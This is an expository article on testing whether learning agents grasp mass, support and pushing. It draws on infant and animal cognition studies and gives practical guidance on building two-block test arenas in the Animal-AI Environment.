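# Testing whether learning agents understand mass, support and pushing

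## Objects, forces and learning agents: the background

Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to predict how objects will move, fall, rest and collide, without using formal physics. People use it when they stack plates or push a stuck door. Researchers want to know whether a learning agent can acquire it too. A learning agent is a program that observes a world, acts in it and changes its behaviour with experience. To test this, researchers can place the agent in a simulated room with some objects and give it a task that involves moving them.

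A simple trial could place food on the far side of a wall that runs across the room, with a grey box plugging each of the wall's two gaps. The boxes are the same size and colour, but one slides away when the agent pushes it and the other hardly moves. Such a trial could be built in the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated 3D arena for tasks modelled on animal experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) lists a light block with a mass of 1 and a heavy block with a mass of 2, both plain grey.

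The agent cannot tell which box to push by looking at them. It has to try one and use the result to choose its next move. If it pushes the heavy box until time runs out, it has not used that result. If it gives the heavy box a short shove and then crosses to the other gap, it may have learned from the push. One success proves little, though, because an agent that always goes left will reach the food whenever the light box is on the left.

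### Mass, force, friction and support

Mass is a measure of how much material an object contains. It stays the same when the object moves or changes shape, according to *What are the differences between mass, weight, force and load?*, an explainer from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Weight, in the scientific sense, is the pull of gravity on the object. A one-kilogram box weighs about 9.8 newtons (the unit of force) on Earth and about a sixth of that on the Moon, but its mass is the same in both places. In a room where gravity is constant, a box with more mass always weighs more, so the everyday words "heavy" and "light" can describe either mass or weight without causing confusion. An agent that has learned "big means heavy" will sometimes be wrong, however. A beach ball, for example, is much bigger than a brick but much lighter.

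A force is a push or a pull, with a strength and a direction. An object's mass determines how much it accelerates under a given force. LibreTexts' *Mass and inertia* explains that if the same net force gives a box half the acceleration of a one-kilogram standard, the box has a mass of two kilograms. This resistance to changes in motion is called inertia, and it lets an agent without scales compare the masses of two objects by pushing them with the same force.

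Friction increases the contrast between how light and heavy boxes respond to a push. It resists sliding where two surfaces touch, and between dry surfaces it is proportional to how hard they press together. On a level floor a box presses down with its own weight, so doubling its mass doubles the friction. In the usual approximation, a box of mass *m* stays where it is until the push *F* exceeds *μmg*, where *g* is the strength of gravity and *μ*, the coefficient of friction, measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. Above that threshold the box accelerates at *F/m* − *μg*.

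Suppose the light box needs a push of 1 unit to start moving, so the heavy box, which has twice the mass, needs 2. A push of 1.5 units moves only the light box. A push of 2.5 units moves both, but the heavy box accelerates at a sixth of the light one's rate. This calculation ignores the slightly greater force usually needed to start a slide than to keep it going. Voudouris and colleagues describe the friction in their arena as high for all objects, so a modest difference in mass there could make a large difference to what an agent can move.

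Support keeps an object from falling by pushing up on it as hard as gravity pulls it down. Physicists call this upward push the normal force, where "normal" means perpendicular. The support also has to be in the right place. A block sticking out over a ledge tips once its centre of mass, the point about which its weight balances, passes the edge. Two evenly filled blocks of the same shape tip at the same overhang, even if one is twice as heavy.

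Walls and ramps in the Animal-AI arena are fixed, so no push can move them. A very heavy box will move if the agent pushes hard enough, but the agent may have trouble telling it from a fixed object. If the push is too gentle, friction cancels it exactly and the box stays still, as a wall would. The agent can tell the two apart only by pushing harder or by drawing on earlier experience with objects that look like walls.

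### How a learning agent learns

Many of the agents in these tests learn by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as turning left or driving forward. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. For example, it might receive a reward of 1 for touching food. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to increase the total reward.

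An episode is one run from a starting arrangement to an end point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an episode that ends when a robot reaches its goal or falls over. The environment then resets and the next episode begins, perhaps with the boxes in new places.

Reward that comes later usually counts for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An agent that wastes two steps on a box that won't move therefore loses very little reward in one episode. Over a long training run, such small losses can be enough for the agent to learn to give up sooner.

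The reward in this scheme depends on food and perhaps time, but not on mass, so any habit that brings in food will grow stronger, whether or not it has anything to do with how heavy things are. An agent could learn to push what is in front of it and turn away if the picture stops changing. That policy would do quite well in the two-box trial, but the score from one trial isn't enough to decide whether it counts as a grasp of mass.

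Much of the theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state of the world contains everything the agent needs to choose well. A single image of two identical grey boxes does not meet this condition, because it does not show which one is heavy. Murphy describes a family of problems in which a hidden quantity, the "context", stays constant and affects how the world responds. The mass of a box fits this description. An agent facing such a problem needs some form of memory so that it can use what happened during the last push to choose the next one.

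How much memory an agent needs depends on which visible features indicate an object's weight. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a small world of blocks in which heavier blocks can push lighter ones. In the easiest version, the intensity of a block's colour shows its weight. A harder version hides the weight but always gives each shape the same weight, so the agent can learn the pairing and rely on it afterwards. In the hardest version, neither colour nor shape helps, so the agent has to interact with the blocks to find out their order by weight. High scores in the easiest and hardest versions are therefore evidence of quite different abilities.

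### What a world model adds

An agent can learn everything described so far by trial and error, without an explicit model of how the world works. Engineers call this model-free learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes it from model-based learning, in which the agent also uses a model of its environment. The part of an agent that predicts what will happen next, given what the agent observes and does, is now called a world model.

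People use the term "world model" loosely, and the surveys differ somewhat on what it covers. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a world model to predict the next state from the current state and an action, which excludes programs that only generate plausible video. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the action optional and counts some video generators as candidates, provided their output represents how an agent's task environment changes over time. It classes systems that go straight from images and instructions to actions as policies. The stricter definition is more useful for questions about pushing, which concern what happens if the agent pushes.

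*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) splits a typical world model into four parts. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A running memory combines those numbers with earlier ones and with the agent's past actions. A dynamics model then predicts the next compressed state, usually as a range of possibilities. A decoder can turn a compressed state back into an image, which helps with training and lets people inspect the prediction. The two-box trial depends mostly on the memory, because the agent can infer a box's weight only from how the box responded to an earlier push.

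With these parts, the agent can imagine ten steps of pushing the left box and ten of pushing the right, then choose the push with the better predicted outcome. Oh uses "rollout" only for an imagined sequence like this and "trajectory" only for one the agent actually goes through.

The larger benefit of a world model is that the agent can reuse it for new tasks. Oh argues that an agent that learns a policy from reward alone must learn again from scratch for each new task, whereas a world model keeps what the agent has learned about the world separate from its goal. Suppose the next task requires a box that will stay put when a ball rolls into it. An agent whose policy is "go to the box that slides" would choose the wrong box, while an agent that can predict how each box will respond needs only a new goal.

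That argument assumes an accurate model, but a learned model may get the relevant physics wrong. A box's mass affects the image only in the few moments when something pushes the box or runs into it. A world model could therefore predict nearly every frame of an episode correctly and still be wrong about mass.

### Affordances

Whether a box can be pushed depends on who is pushing it. The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for something an object lets a particular agent do with it, such as push it, climb it or stand on it. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, he proposed that seeing the layout of surfaces may already mean seeing their affordances, a hypothesis he called radical.

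The same object affords different things to different creatures. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a full cup, which affords drinking to a thirsty person but drowning to a spider, while an empty cup would afford the spider a place to hide from a toad. Affordances don't depend on what the creature wants, so an apple still affords eating to someone who has just had lunch. Theorists have argued for decades over whether an affordance is a property of the object, matched by some ability in the animal, or a relation between the two. Experimenters don't need to settle this, because on either view a test has to take account of the agent's body as well as the object.

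*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the first description of the simulator, specifies that the agent cannot hold objects and pushes them by moving into them, so it can push some boxes but cannot lift any. If a programmer doubled the agent's forward force, it could push some boxes that had been obstacles, even though the boxes had not changed. Whether a box is pushable therefore depends on the agent as well as the box, while mass is a property of the box alone, so an agent could know one and misjudge the other.

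### Answering, watching and acting

Rutar and colleagues treat intuitive physics, a tacit knowledge of objects, space and causality, as the most basic part of the world models that people and animals have. Researchers still disagree about how people do it. One account holds that the mind runs a rough simulation of the scene, much as a video game computes its next frame. Another holds that people use rules of thumb, such as expecting a tall tower to fall. People also make systematic errors. When asked to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a spiral tube, many draw it still curving. A machine therefore does not have to get physics perfectly right, but agreement with human judgement is not quite the right standard either.

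The tests grew out of work with infants and animals, who cannot explain what they expect. They now take three forms.

In some tests, the system receives a picture, a video or a description and answers a question about it, either in words or by picking from a list. These tests are simple to run, but they are also easy to pass without understanding the physics, since the wording or the look of a scene may give the answer away. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes one remedy, a benchmark called MVP. Each question in it applies to two videos that look almost the same but have opposite correct answers. The system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so it can't score by always giving the same answer.

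Other tests measure how a learner reacts to events it is shown. They follow the violation-of-expectation experiment, in which an infant sees a possible and an impossible event and the researcher records which one the infant looks at longer. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the counterpart of looking time for a video model is a surprise score, which should be higher for the physically impossible clip than for the possible one. *IntPhys 2* (2025) is a current benchmark of this type. Its clips cover four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths, and do not pass through one another. None of these principles concerns mass, so a model could do well on all four without understanding it.

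In the remaining form, the system has to act. The two-box trial takes this form, and so does *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), in which language models steer an agent around the Animal-AI arena instead of answering questions about it. Acting comes closest to what people usually mean by understanding an object, because the agent has to use its knowledge at the right moment. Failures are also hardest to interpret in this form, since an agent that doesn't reach the food may not know which box is heavy, or may know and still steer into the wall.

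## What would count as understanding mass, support and pushing

An agent that picks the light box in nine out of ten two-box trials may only have a habit that happens to suit those trials. It may instead have found out that one box is heavier and be able to use that fact for something other than getting through a gap, which is roughly what people usually mean by understanding mass. More trials of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

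### A ladder of evidence

Researchers can rank evidence of understanding by how many simpler explanations it rules out. The four levels below range from reacting to a familiar cue to handling objects and layouts that are new to the agent.

| What the agent does | Mass | Support | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to a familiar cue | Goes to the pale box, after training in which pale boxes were always light | Stays off a narrow plank that has often tipped under it | Drives into familiar brown boxes and steers around familiar grey walls |
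| Finds out the property by acting | Nudges two identical boxes and leaves the one that hardly moves | Eases onto an unfamiliar plank and backs off when it starts to tip | Gives a hard shove to a grey object that could be a box or a wall |
| Uses the property for a new goal | Having only cleared light boxes out of gaps, picks the heavy one to stop a rolling ball | Having only used blocks as steps, knocks one out from under a shelf to bring food down | Having only pushed boxes out of its way, pushes one into a ditch to make a bridge |
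| Transfers it to new objects and layouts | Having met only boxes, picks the heavier of two cylinders after seeing how far each one knocks a ball | Having met only evenly shaped blocks, steps onto the lopsided one that will hold and avoids the one that will tip | Having pushed only boxes, uses a long bar in a new room to push food that it can't reach |

The order reflects the strength of the evidence, and learners may acquire the abilities in a different order. Infants react to impossible events months before they can do much with their hands, whereas an agent trained by reward may push boxes skilfully but have no expectations about a box it only watches.

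Whether a goal is new also depends on what the learner has done before. Stopping a ball with a heavy box is a new goal only if nothing in training rewarded it. An experimenter can check this for an artificial agent by recording every episode it experiences, but nobody knows everything that a crow or a baby has seen.

### What infants expect of a box on a platform

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied infants by watching how they handled objects, and concluded that they had very little physical knowledge in their first year. But a baby who fails to search for a hidden toy may know where it is and lack the motor skill to get it. In the 1980s psychologists began measuring how long infants looked at possible and impossible events instead.

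*The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy* (Baillargeon, 2002) describes a series of such experiments on support. The infant watches a box in some position relative to a platform and judges, in effect, whether it should stay there when a hand lets go. In one version, described in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a gloved hand released a box either on the platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed put in both cases. Infants of 4.5 months looked longer at the box in mid-air. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box, so the odd position alone did not explain the longer looking.

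The expectations change in a fairly regular order:

- At about 3 months, infants expect a box to stay up if it touches the platform anywhere, even if it only touches the side.
- At 4.5 to 5.5 months, they expect it to stay up only if it is on top. Girls reach this point a few weeks before boys.
- At about 6.5 months, the amount of contact starts to matter, and a box with only a small part of its base on the platform should fall. Baillargeon's preliminary data suggested that infants at first want about two-thirds of the base on the platform and only later accept half.
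- At about 8 months, they accept less than half, provided that the middle of the base rests on something.
- At about 12.5 to 13 months, they take the shape of the whole box into account. They now expect an L-shaped box to fall if most of it hangs off the platform, even with half of its base on.

For an evenly filled rectangular box sticking out over an edge, the "half the base" rule and the centre-of-mass rule give the same answer, so tests with ordinary boxes can't show which rule a learner is using. Tests need a less typical case, such as a lopsided box or a narrow post, to distinguish the two.

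Infants get some of these awkward cases wrong. Margoni and colleagues report that 7.5-month-olds looked longer when a box balanced on a narrow support under the middle third of its base. Infants of 11 to 12 months looked longer when a lopsided box fell with half of its base, at the smaller end, on the support. Both outcomes are physically ordinary, but each broke an incomplete rule that the infants were using.

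These mistakes matter to a dispute over whether infants have rules at all. Some critics proposed that infants store something like videotapes of past events and pay attention when what they see matches none of them. Baillargeon replies that this would explain longer looking at impossible events, which no infant has seen, but not at possible ones. The reply isn't decisive for support, because a baby may never have seen a box balanced on a narrow post either. It works better for everyday events such as Baillargeon's main example, in which 2.5-month-olds are surprised when an object passing behind a screen shows through a large opening in it.

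In a teaching experiment, 11-month-old infants, who were too young to know the rule about lopsided boxes, watched three pairs of events with three different boxes. Half of each box's base was always on the platform, and the box stayed up when its larger end was on the platform and fell when its smaller end was. The infants then looked longer at a new, L-shaped box resting on its smaller end than at one resting on its larger end, so six demonstrations were enough to change what they expected of an unfamiliar object. Another group saw the opposite outcomes, with boxes staying up on their smaller ends, and did not learn the reversed rule.

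Baillargeon suggests two possible explanations for the failure. Infants may accept only rules that they can explain, perhaps by reasoning that the heavier end pulls the box down. Or they may already have observed some lopsided objects, and the reversed demonstrations contradicted what they had seen. The experiment did not show which explanation is right.

Even a rule that infants have can be narrow. In one study Baillargeon cites, 13-month-olds correctly judged whether a stack would stay up when they thought it was made of two boxes, but failed when they thought it was made of three.

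### Rolling one object into another

Experimenters can use collisions to test understanding of weight without asking anyone to lift anything. In a 1994 experiment by Kotovsky and Baillargeon, 11-month-olds first handled a small, a medium and a large cylinder, so they knew that the cylinders differed in weight. They then watched the medium cylinder roll down a ramp and hit a wheeled toy bug, which rolled to the middle of a track. Infants who next saw the small cylinder send the bug to the end of the track looked longer than infants who saw the large cylinder do so.

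As a check, other infants first saw the medium cylinder send the bug to the end of the track. This gave them no reason to expect the small cylinder to send it less far, and they looked equally long at both events.

Infants learn less from repetition alone. Baillargeon describes 5.5-month-olds who repeatedly saw the same cylinder hit the same bug, and then looked longer when the bug rolled farther than before. They had learned how far that bug rolled, but in Baillargeon's view, no number of repeats could have taught them that heavier things knock other things farther, because nothing varied. On the ladder, these infants reacted to a change in a familiar event, while the 11-month-olds worked out what to expect from a cylinder they had not yet seen in a collision.

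In the 1994 study, the heavier cylinders were also bigger. *Perception of Size and Mass Relationships of Moving and Stationary Object* (2023) notes that size is a cue to mass, since larger objects are often heavier. An infant could therefore pass by using a rule about size, without understanding weight.

Wang and Baillargeon gave 10-month-olds a blue and a yellow cylinder of the same size to hold, one at a time. Both cylinders were light for half of the infants, but for the others the yellow one was so heavy that the experimenter had to lay it on the infant's lap. All of the infants then saw the yellow cylinder roll down a ramp and move a box a short way, after which the blue cylinder hit the same box and the box stayed still. The infants who had felt two light cylinders looked longer at this than those who had felt one light and one heavy. Both groups saw the same events, so the difference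 must have come from what they had felt.

That is good evidence that infants carry weight information from touch to sight, but weaker evidence that they know what weight does. An infant who has felt that two cylinders differ might treat them as different kinds of thing, and so have no expectation about the second. The 1994 result is harder to explain that way, because the small and large cylinders both differed from the medium one, yet infants looked longer only when the small one succeeded. The two studies support each other because the touch study rules out size as the cue and the 1994 study shows that infants expect the effect to go in the right direction.

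The effect also disappears easily. When another team showed animated collisions to 10-month-olds, only infants with more sensitive mothers looked longer at the unexpected outcome. Margoni and colleagues suggest that the other infants were too stressed to take in the unfamiliar animations. An infant or an agent may therefore fail such a test for reasons that have little to do with its understanding of physics.

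### Using weight, and finding it out

Infants look longer at surprising events, and they also start to investigate them. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment in which 11-month-olds saw an object either float without support or pass through a solid wall. When they were able to handle the object, those who had seen it float tended to drop it repeatedly, and those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it. Each action suited the property in doubt, which suggests that the infants were looking for an explanation. Perez and Feigenson point out, however, that the infants may only have been trying to make the surprising event happen again.

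Once children reach preschool age, experimenters can give them a practical reason to care about weight. In *Preschool physics*, an experimenter explains to the child that she will get a toy duck that sits on a platform partway down a ramp. She launches two cones from the top, one at a time. The heavy cone knocks the duck to the bottom, where she can pick it up, but the light cone gets stuck on the platform with the duck. An agent could face nearly the same problem if it had to choose between a light and a heavy block by weight to reach some other goal.

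Animals can be compared in a similar way. Rooks, which are birds of the crow family, like to peer through small holes, and Bird and Emery (2010) used this habit in *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies* to show them pictures of objects on a screen at the back of a box. The birds looked longer at an object in mid-air, at one stuck to the side of a base, and at one with only a sliver of its bottom on the base. In similar studies, chimpanzees and Japanese monkeys reacted to the object in mid-air and the barely supported one, but not to the one stuck to the side. On this measure, they resembled a 3-month-old baby more than a rook.

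Whether any animal has an idea of weight is more contentious. Daniel Povinelli's *World Without Weight* (2012) reports a long series of experiments in which chimpanzees learned to sort objects by how heavy they felt. Povinelli argues that they respond to the effort of lifting and do not think of weight as a hidden property that explains what objects do to each other. *Great Apes Use Weight as a Cue to Find Hidden Food* (Schrauf and Call, 2011) found that apes could use weight to tell where food was. This doesn't refute Povinelli, since a feeling of effort would be enough to find the food.

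A sceptic would find it harder to explain the behaviour of New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. Jelbert and colleagues (2019) trained crows to pick out either light or heavy objects for a reward. They then hung pairs of unfamiliar objects in front of an electric fan, where the light one swung and the heavy one barely moved. The crows tended to choose correctly after watching the objects in the breeze, but not when the fan was off. They could not have been guided by the feeling of effort, because they had not lifted the objects. A sceptic could still say that the crows had learned long before the experiment that things that flutter are easy to carry.

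### What success proves

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues want to bring this tradition to artificial agents. They argue that human common sense rests on capacities for dealing with objects, space and causality, that many animals share these capacities, and that experimenters can test them without language. Experimenters can give an agent that learns by reward in a simulated 3D room much the same tasks as a rook or an ape, with a green sphere in place of food.

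Shanahan and colleagues set a strict standard of proof. A squirrel's skill at cracking nuts is little evidence that it understands that a nutshell is a container, because the skill may be innate or learned by trial and error. Likewise, an agent's high score on the tasks it trained on is very little evidence of understanding. The agent has to solve transfer tasks on the first attempt or within a few, and success after more training doesn't count. An agent that trained on one style of container and passed with another would not convince them. They would prefer to train it on an altogether different task with hidden objects and then give it a standard animal experiment.

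They also look at what an agent does when it first meets an unfamiliar object. If the agent approaches the object, looks behind it and pushes it, that suggests it treats it as an object. Agents often succeed in 3D worlds by exploiting patterns in the pixels instead, and these agents don't know what to do with a shape they haven't seen before.

On one account, two principles explain both support and pushing. The first is that things fall unless something prevents it, and the second is that the surface of one solid object is a barrier to another. Together they give the concept of support, and the second also explains why an object moves when something presses against it. Neither principle covers mass, which needs its own tests.

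Rutar and colleagues divide the understanding of objects into three core capabilities: picking objects out of a scene, predicting how they will behave, and recognising what can be done with them. In people and animals, each capability supports the others. They worry that most AI benchmarks test one capability at a time and supply whatever the other two would have provided. Researchers can use these benchmarks to find out whether a system has an isolated ability, but not whether its abilities work together.

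Rutar and colleagues discuss Physion, a benchmark in which models predict the outcomes of simulated events such as falls and collisions. Models with direct access to the simulator's physical state did better than models that worked only from images. A high score from a model with that access is some evidence that it can predict, but the model never had to find the objects. Rutar and colleagues see more promise in having a language model steer an agent around the Animal-AI arena, because the model then has to see, predict and act in a single task.

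Failures on combined tasks are hard to interpret, so it helps to test each ability separately and then test them together, using the same objects throughout. If an agent can point out the heavy box, and can block a ball when someone marks the right box for it, but picks the wrong box when it has to do both, its problem is in combining the two abilities.

However, demanding perfect integration would be a mistake, because a standard that disqualifies agents for having narrow rules would also disqualify babies. According to Baillargeon, infants understand at about 3.5 months that a tall object should stick out above a short screen, but not until about 7.5 months that it should stick out of a short container. They learn about height separately for each kind of event.

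### Telling a concept from a set of habits

One objection to these tests is that an agent could pass any of them with a large enough set of learned habits. A habit of leaving alone things that don't slide would be enough to pass one trial, and a habit of staying off things that stick out would be enough to pass another. Varied training strengthens the objection, because an agent that has been through a million different rooms will find few rooms truly new. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with keas, a species of parrot from New Zealand. Keas are good at getting food out of unfamiliar objects, but they may be responding to cracks and seams like those on familiar ones. Shanahan and colleagues also say it is an open question how to measure the gap between what an agent has trained on and what it can cope with afterwards.

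The two hypotheses make different predictions because they differ in how much an agent has to learn. For example, ten boxes that look different, five uses for them (such as clearing a gap, stopping a ball or holding down a lever) and ten layouts make 500 combinations. An agent with a separate habit for each combination has to learn 500 habits, whereas an agent that stores one weight for each box has to learn only the ten weights and how weight matters to each of the five uses, and can work out the rest.

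An experimenter could therefore let three of the boxes appear in training only as obstacles in gaps, and then test whether the agent can choose the right one to stop a ball. Leaving out scattered combinations would be less informative, because each would closely resemble combinations the agent had trained on, and neural networks generalise to such cases easily.

A more direct test is to make a familiar light box heavy without changing its appearance, then let the agent push it once. If the agent has a single record of the box's weight, that push should change its choices for all five uses. If it has separate habits, it may stop trying to clear that box out of gaps but keep treating it as light in its other uses. Wang and Baillargeon's experiment with the cylinders followed the same logic, since what the infants felt in their hands changed what they expected to see on a ramp.

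Mistakes can also help show whether an agent has a general rule or many separate habits. An agent with the rule "a block stays up if half of its base is on something" should fail on lopsided blocks and narrow posts in every room and every colour, much as infants do. An agent with many habits should instead fail where its training has gaps. The experimenters have the full training record, so they can predict where those gaps are before running the test.

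Learning speed is a less reliable guide. An agent that already understands support should learn a true rule about lopsided blocks faster than a reversed one, but so would an agent that had only seen a few lopsided blocks fall normally. Baillargeon found the same ambiguity in the teaching experiment.

An agent that passes all of these tests might store only a number for how sluggishly a box moved, and use it in whatever it does with that box. Whether a sceptic is right to call this habit is mostly a question of words. If the agent can update the number with one push, and the number guides every choice in which weight matters, then it does what a concept of weight is supposed to do.

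## Building the test world from blocks, ramps and walls

Experimenters running these tests must control what every object weighs, what it looks like and when the agent first encounters it. This is difficult with real boxes and much easier in a simulator. The Animal-AI Environment is a good detailed example because it already includes the blocks, ramps and walls these tests need.

### The arena and the agent

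The arena is a fenced square floor, 40 units by 40. The agent is a ball one unit across, which human players see as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. At each time step it can drive forwards, backwards or neither, and it can also turn 6 degrees left, 6 degrees right or keep its heading, which gives nine possible actions. A half-turn takes 30 steps.

When the agent drives, the program applies a force to the ball. The game software's physics engine then calculates how objects move, accounting for gravity, the upward push of surfaces, collisions, friction, and a drag that grows with an object's size. The driving force has only one strength, so the agent can't press gently on a box and then harder, as a person would. It can only change its run-up, or drive for a single step and wait.

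An episode starts with a reward of 0, and the agent loses 1/*t* at every step, where *t* is the time limit in steps. Voudouris and colleagues compare this penalty to the hunger of a laboratory animal deprived of food before a test. Touching the food adds a reward that depends on the food's size. With a limit of 500 steps and food worth 2, an agent that reaches the food at step 200 finishes with 2 − 200/500 = 1.6. If the tester sets the limit to 0, there is no penalty and no time limit.

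The tester also chooses a pass mark, the minimum reward for an episode to count as a success. In this example, every agent that reaches the food in time passes with a mark of 1, but only those that reach it within 250 steps pass with a mark of 1.5. At the higher mark, an agent that knows which block is light but steers badly could fail.

### Fixed and movable objects

Five kinds of object never move: opaque walls, transparent walls, opaque tunnels, transparent tunnels and ramps. The tester can resize and turn them all, so a low, wide wall can serve as a platform. Voudouris and colleagues say the agent can climb ramps up to four times as high as they are long, which is a slope of about 76 degrees. Because that is so steep, it would be sensible to drive up any steep ramp before building a test around it.

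The agent can push six kinds of object. The light block has a mass of 1 and the heavy block a mass of 2, while the U-shaped, L-shaped and J-shaped blocks and the open-topped hollow box each have a mass of 1.5. The agent can use the U-shaped block to pull things towards itself as well as push them away. Beyret and colleagues, who described the first version of the simulator in 2019, gave the U and L shapes a mass of 3, so results from that version may not hold for the current one. They also gave the agent a mass of 1, the same as the light block.

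In that first specification, each block has a fixed mass, whatever its size, and each side can be from half a unit to ten units long. A small heavy block can therefore outweigh a light block with thousands of times its volume, which helps catch an agent that has learned "big means heavy". Only the relative masses matter, and the values themselves aren't realistic. If a unit is a metre and the masses are in kilograms, as Beyret and colleagues suggest, the largest heavy block has less mass than the air it would displace.

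Animal-AI offers a narrow choice of masses. Its documentation lists position, size, rotation and colour as the settings for a block, but not mass. A tester can swap a light block for a heavy one by changing the name in the task file, which is enough for the test in which a familiar box becomes heavier, provided the two blocks look the same. To get a block five times as heavy as another, a tester would have to edit the simulator's source code, which the project publishes.

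### What the agent can see

The agent's main sense is a forward-facing camera. The tester can set its resolution from 4 to 512 pixels a side, in colour or greyscale. Low resolutions make training faster but can hide the objects that matter. If the camera covers 60 degrees and its image is 64 pixels across, a one-unit ball of food 29 units away is about two pixels wide.

For a test of mass, the two blocks also have to look alike. In early versions they had cardboard-like or wood-like surfaces, but in the version that Voudouris and colleagues describe, both are uniform grey with lighter edges.

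According to Animal-AI's *Releases*, the light and heavy blocks were indistinguishable until version 4.2.0, which gave them different textures for visual variety. Testers can now also set the blocks' colours. The Animal-AI Python package now downloads version 4.4.0 by default, so a tester who runs a two-block trial with it may be testing whether the agent remembers which texture goes with a slow push.

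A tester can avoid this by using version 4.1.0 or editing the textures in the source code. Giving both blocks the same colour may not be enough, because the surface pattern could still show through. To check, the tester can photograph each block with the agent's camera from the same position and compare the two images pixel by pixel.

Once the textures match, the colour setting can be used to test whether an agent tells the blocks apart by colour or by the result of a push. For example, the heavy block could be blue throughout training and the light block blue in the test. An agent that goes by colour would then choose the wrong block.

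The simulator can also give the agent its own position, its velocity and a "health" value that falls over time. Velocity is the closest thing the agent has to a sense of effort, because it shows immediately how slowly a heavy block starts to move. An agent with only a camera has to work this out by comparing several images. Even with the velocity, the agent still has to push a block to find out how heavy it is.

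Rays, which are straight lines that the program sends out from the agent, level with the floor, are more of a problem. Each one returns the type and distance of the object it hits. Agents learn faster from rays than from images, but the type may be what they are supposed to discover. In the version that Voudouris and colleagues describe, all movable objects shared one type. The rays therefore did not distinguish light blocks from heavy ones, but they did distinguish blocks from walls, which would spoil a test of whether an agent can work out what will move.

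The current rays distinguish 18 types of object. The hollow box has had its own type since version 4.1.0 of the Python package, so the single type for movable objects has been at least partly split up. Before using rays in a test of mass, a tester should point one at a light block and one at a heavy block from the same distance. If the readings differ, an agent could tell the blocks apart from the rays alone. Rays can also miss food on a platform, because they travel level with the floor. A camera with a velocity reading is better for most of these tests.

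### A complete task file

Each task is a text file in YAML, a format made of names and values. The file for a two-block trial could begin with a time limit of 500 steps and a pass mark of 1, then list the objects below. In each position, *x* runs from left to right, *y* is height, and *z* runs from the front of the arena to the back.

| Object | Position (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Size (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Purpose |
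|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20, 0, 5 | Fixed | Starts near the front, facing the back |
| Transparent wall | 20, 0, 20 | 16, 3, 1 | Blocks the middle but leaves the food in view |
| Two opaque walls | 4.1, 0, 20 and 35.9, 0, 20 | 7.8, 3, 1 | Block the sides, leaving two gaps |
| Light block | 10, 0, 20 | 3.4, 2, 2 | Plugs the left gap |
| Heavy block | 30, 0, 20 | 3.4, 2, 2 | Plugs the right gap |
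| Opaque wall | 20, 0, 34 | 6, 2, 6 | Serves as a platform |
| Ramp | 20, 0, 27.9 | 4, 2, 6 | Leads up to the platform |
| Food | 20, 2.1, 34 | 2, 2, 2 | Sits on the platform |

Each gap is 4 units wide, so a block leaves 0.3 units on either side, too little for the agent to squeeze through. The tester sets a rotation value to make the ramp face the right way. The ramp makes the trial slightly harder, because the agent must also know, or find out, how to get up to the food.

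The agent can push both kinds of block, so the heavy block slows the route through the right gap without closing it. Before testing any agents, the tester should drive both routes with the keyboard, time them, and set the limit between the two times. If the times are too close, the tester can lengthen the gaps into corridors so that the agent has to push each block further.

Small mistakes in the file can change the task without causing an error. The simulator places the agent first and then the other objects in the order listed. In the 2019 version, if two objects overlapped, the simulator left out the second. If the second object had a random position, the simulator tried up to 20 positions before leaving it out. Later versions put the object somewhere else in the arena instead. If the heavy block were left out or moved, the right gap would be open and any agent could drive straight through.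 The project's graphical design tool puts a red border around overlapping objects, but the finished arena is still worth looking at.

### Making varied copies

If the tester enters −1 in place of a number, the simulator chooses that value at random. This works well for the agent's starting position but not for swapping the two blocks, because the simulator would choose each block's position separately and might put neither in a gap.

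The project has a command-line tool that generates many task files from one template. The tester lists the options for each value and can make one value depend on another, so that, for example, the light block always goes in the gap without the heavy block. The tool can produce 48 files from a template with two arrangements of the blocks, two arrangements of their heights (light one taller or heavy one taller), three starting positions and four wall colours. An agent that always goes left would choose the light block in 24 of them, as would one that always chooses the shorter block.

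The tool can also label the files, making it easy to compare results by side or by height. Wall colour should make no difference, so an agent that does much worse with one colour has probably learned something about how the training arenas look.

A tester can record more than passes and failures. Since version 4.1.0, the simulator has included data zones, which log when the agent enters them. A zone in front of each gap would show which block the agent tried first and whether it then switched to another. The tester can also freeze the agent at the start of an episode, without any time penalty, while other objects move, so that it sees a collision before it has to choose a block. The tester can also merge arenas, so that the agent handles some blocks in one room and then moves to another in the same episode.

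### Other worlds

Other simulators let testers control different things. PHYRE, released by Meta AI, is a benchmark of 2D physics puzzles with balls, cups and platforms, grouped into 50 collections of 100 closely related puzzles. I-PHYRE is a later set of 2D puzzles in which the player intervenes while objects are moving. OPEn is a 3D world for agents that explore before they have a task. The Articulated Animal AI Environment is a version of Animal-AI for an agent with limbs. Kinetix is a 2D world that generates huge numbers of different control problems.

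| World | What the player does | What the tester can control especially well |
|---|---|---|
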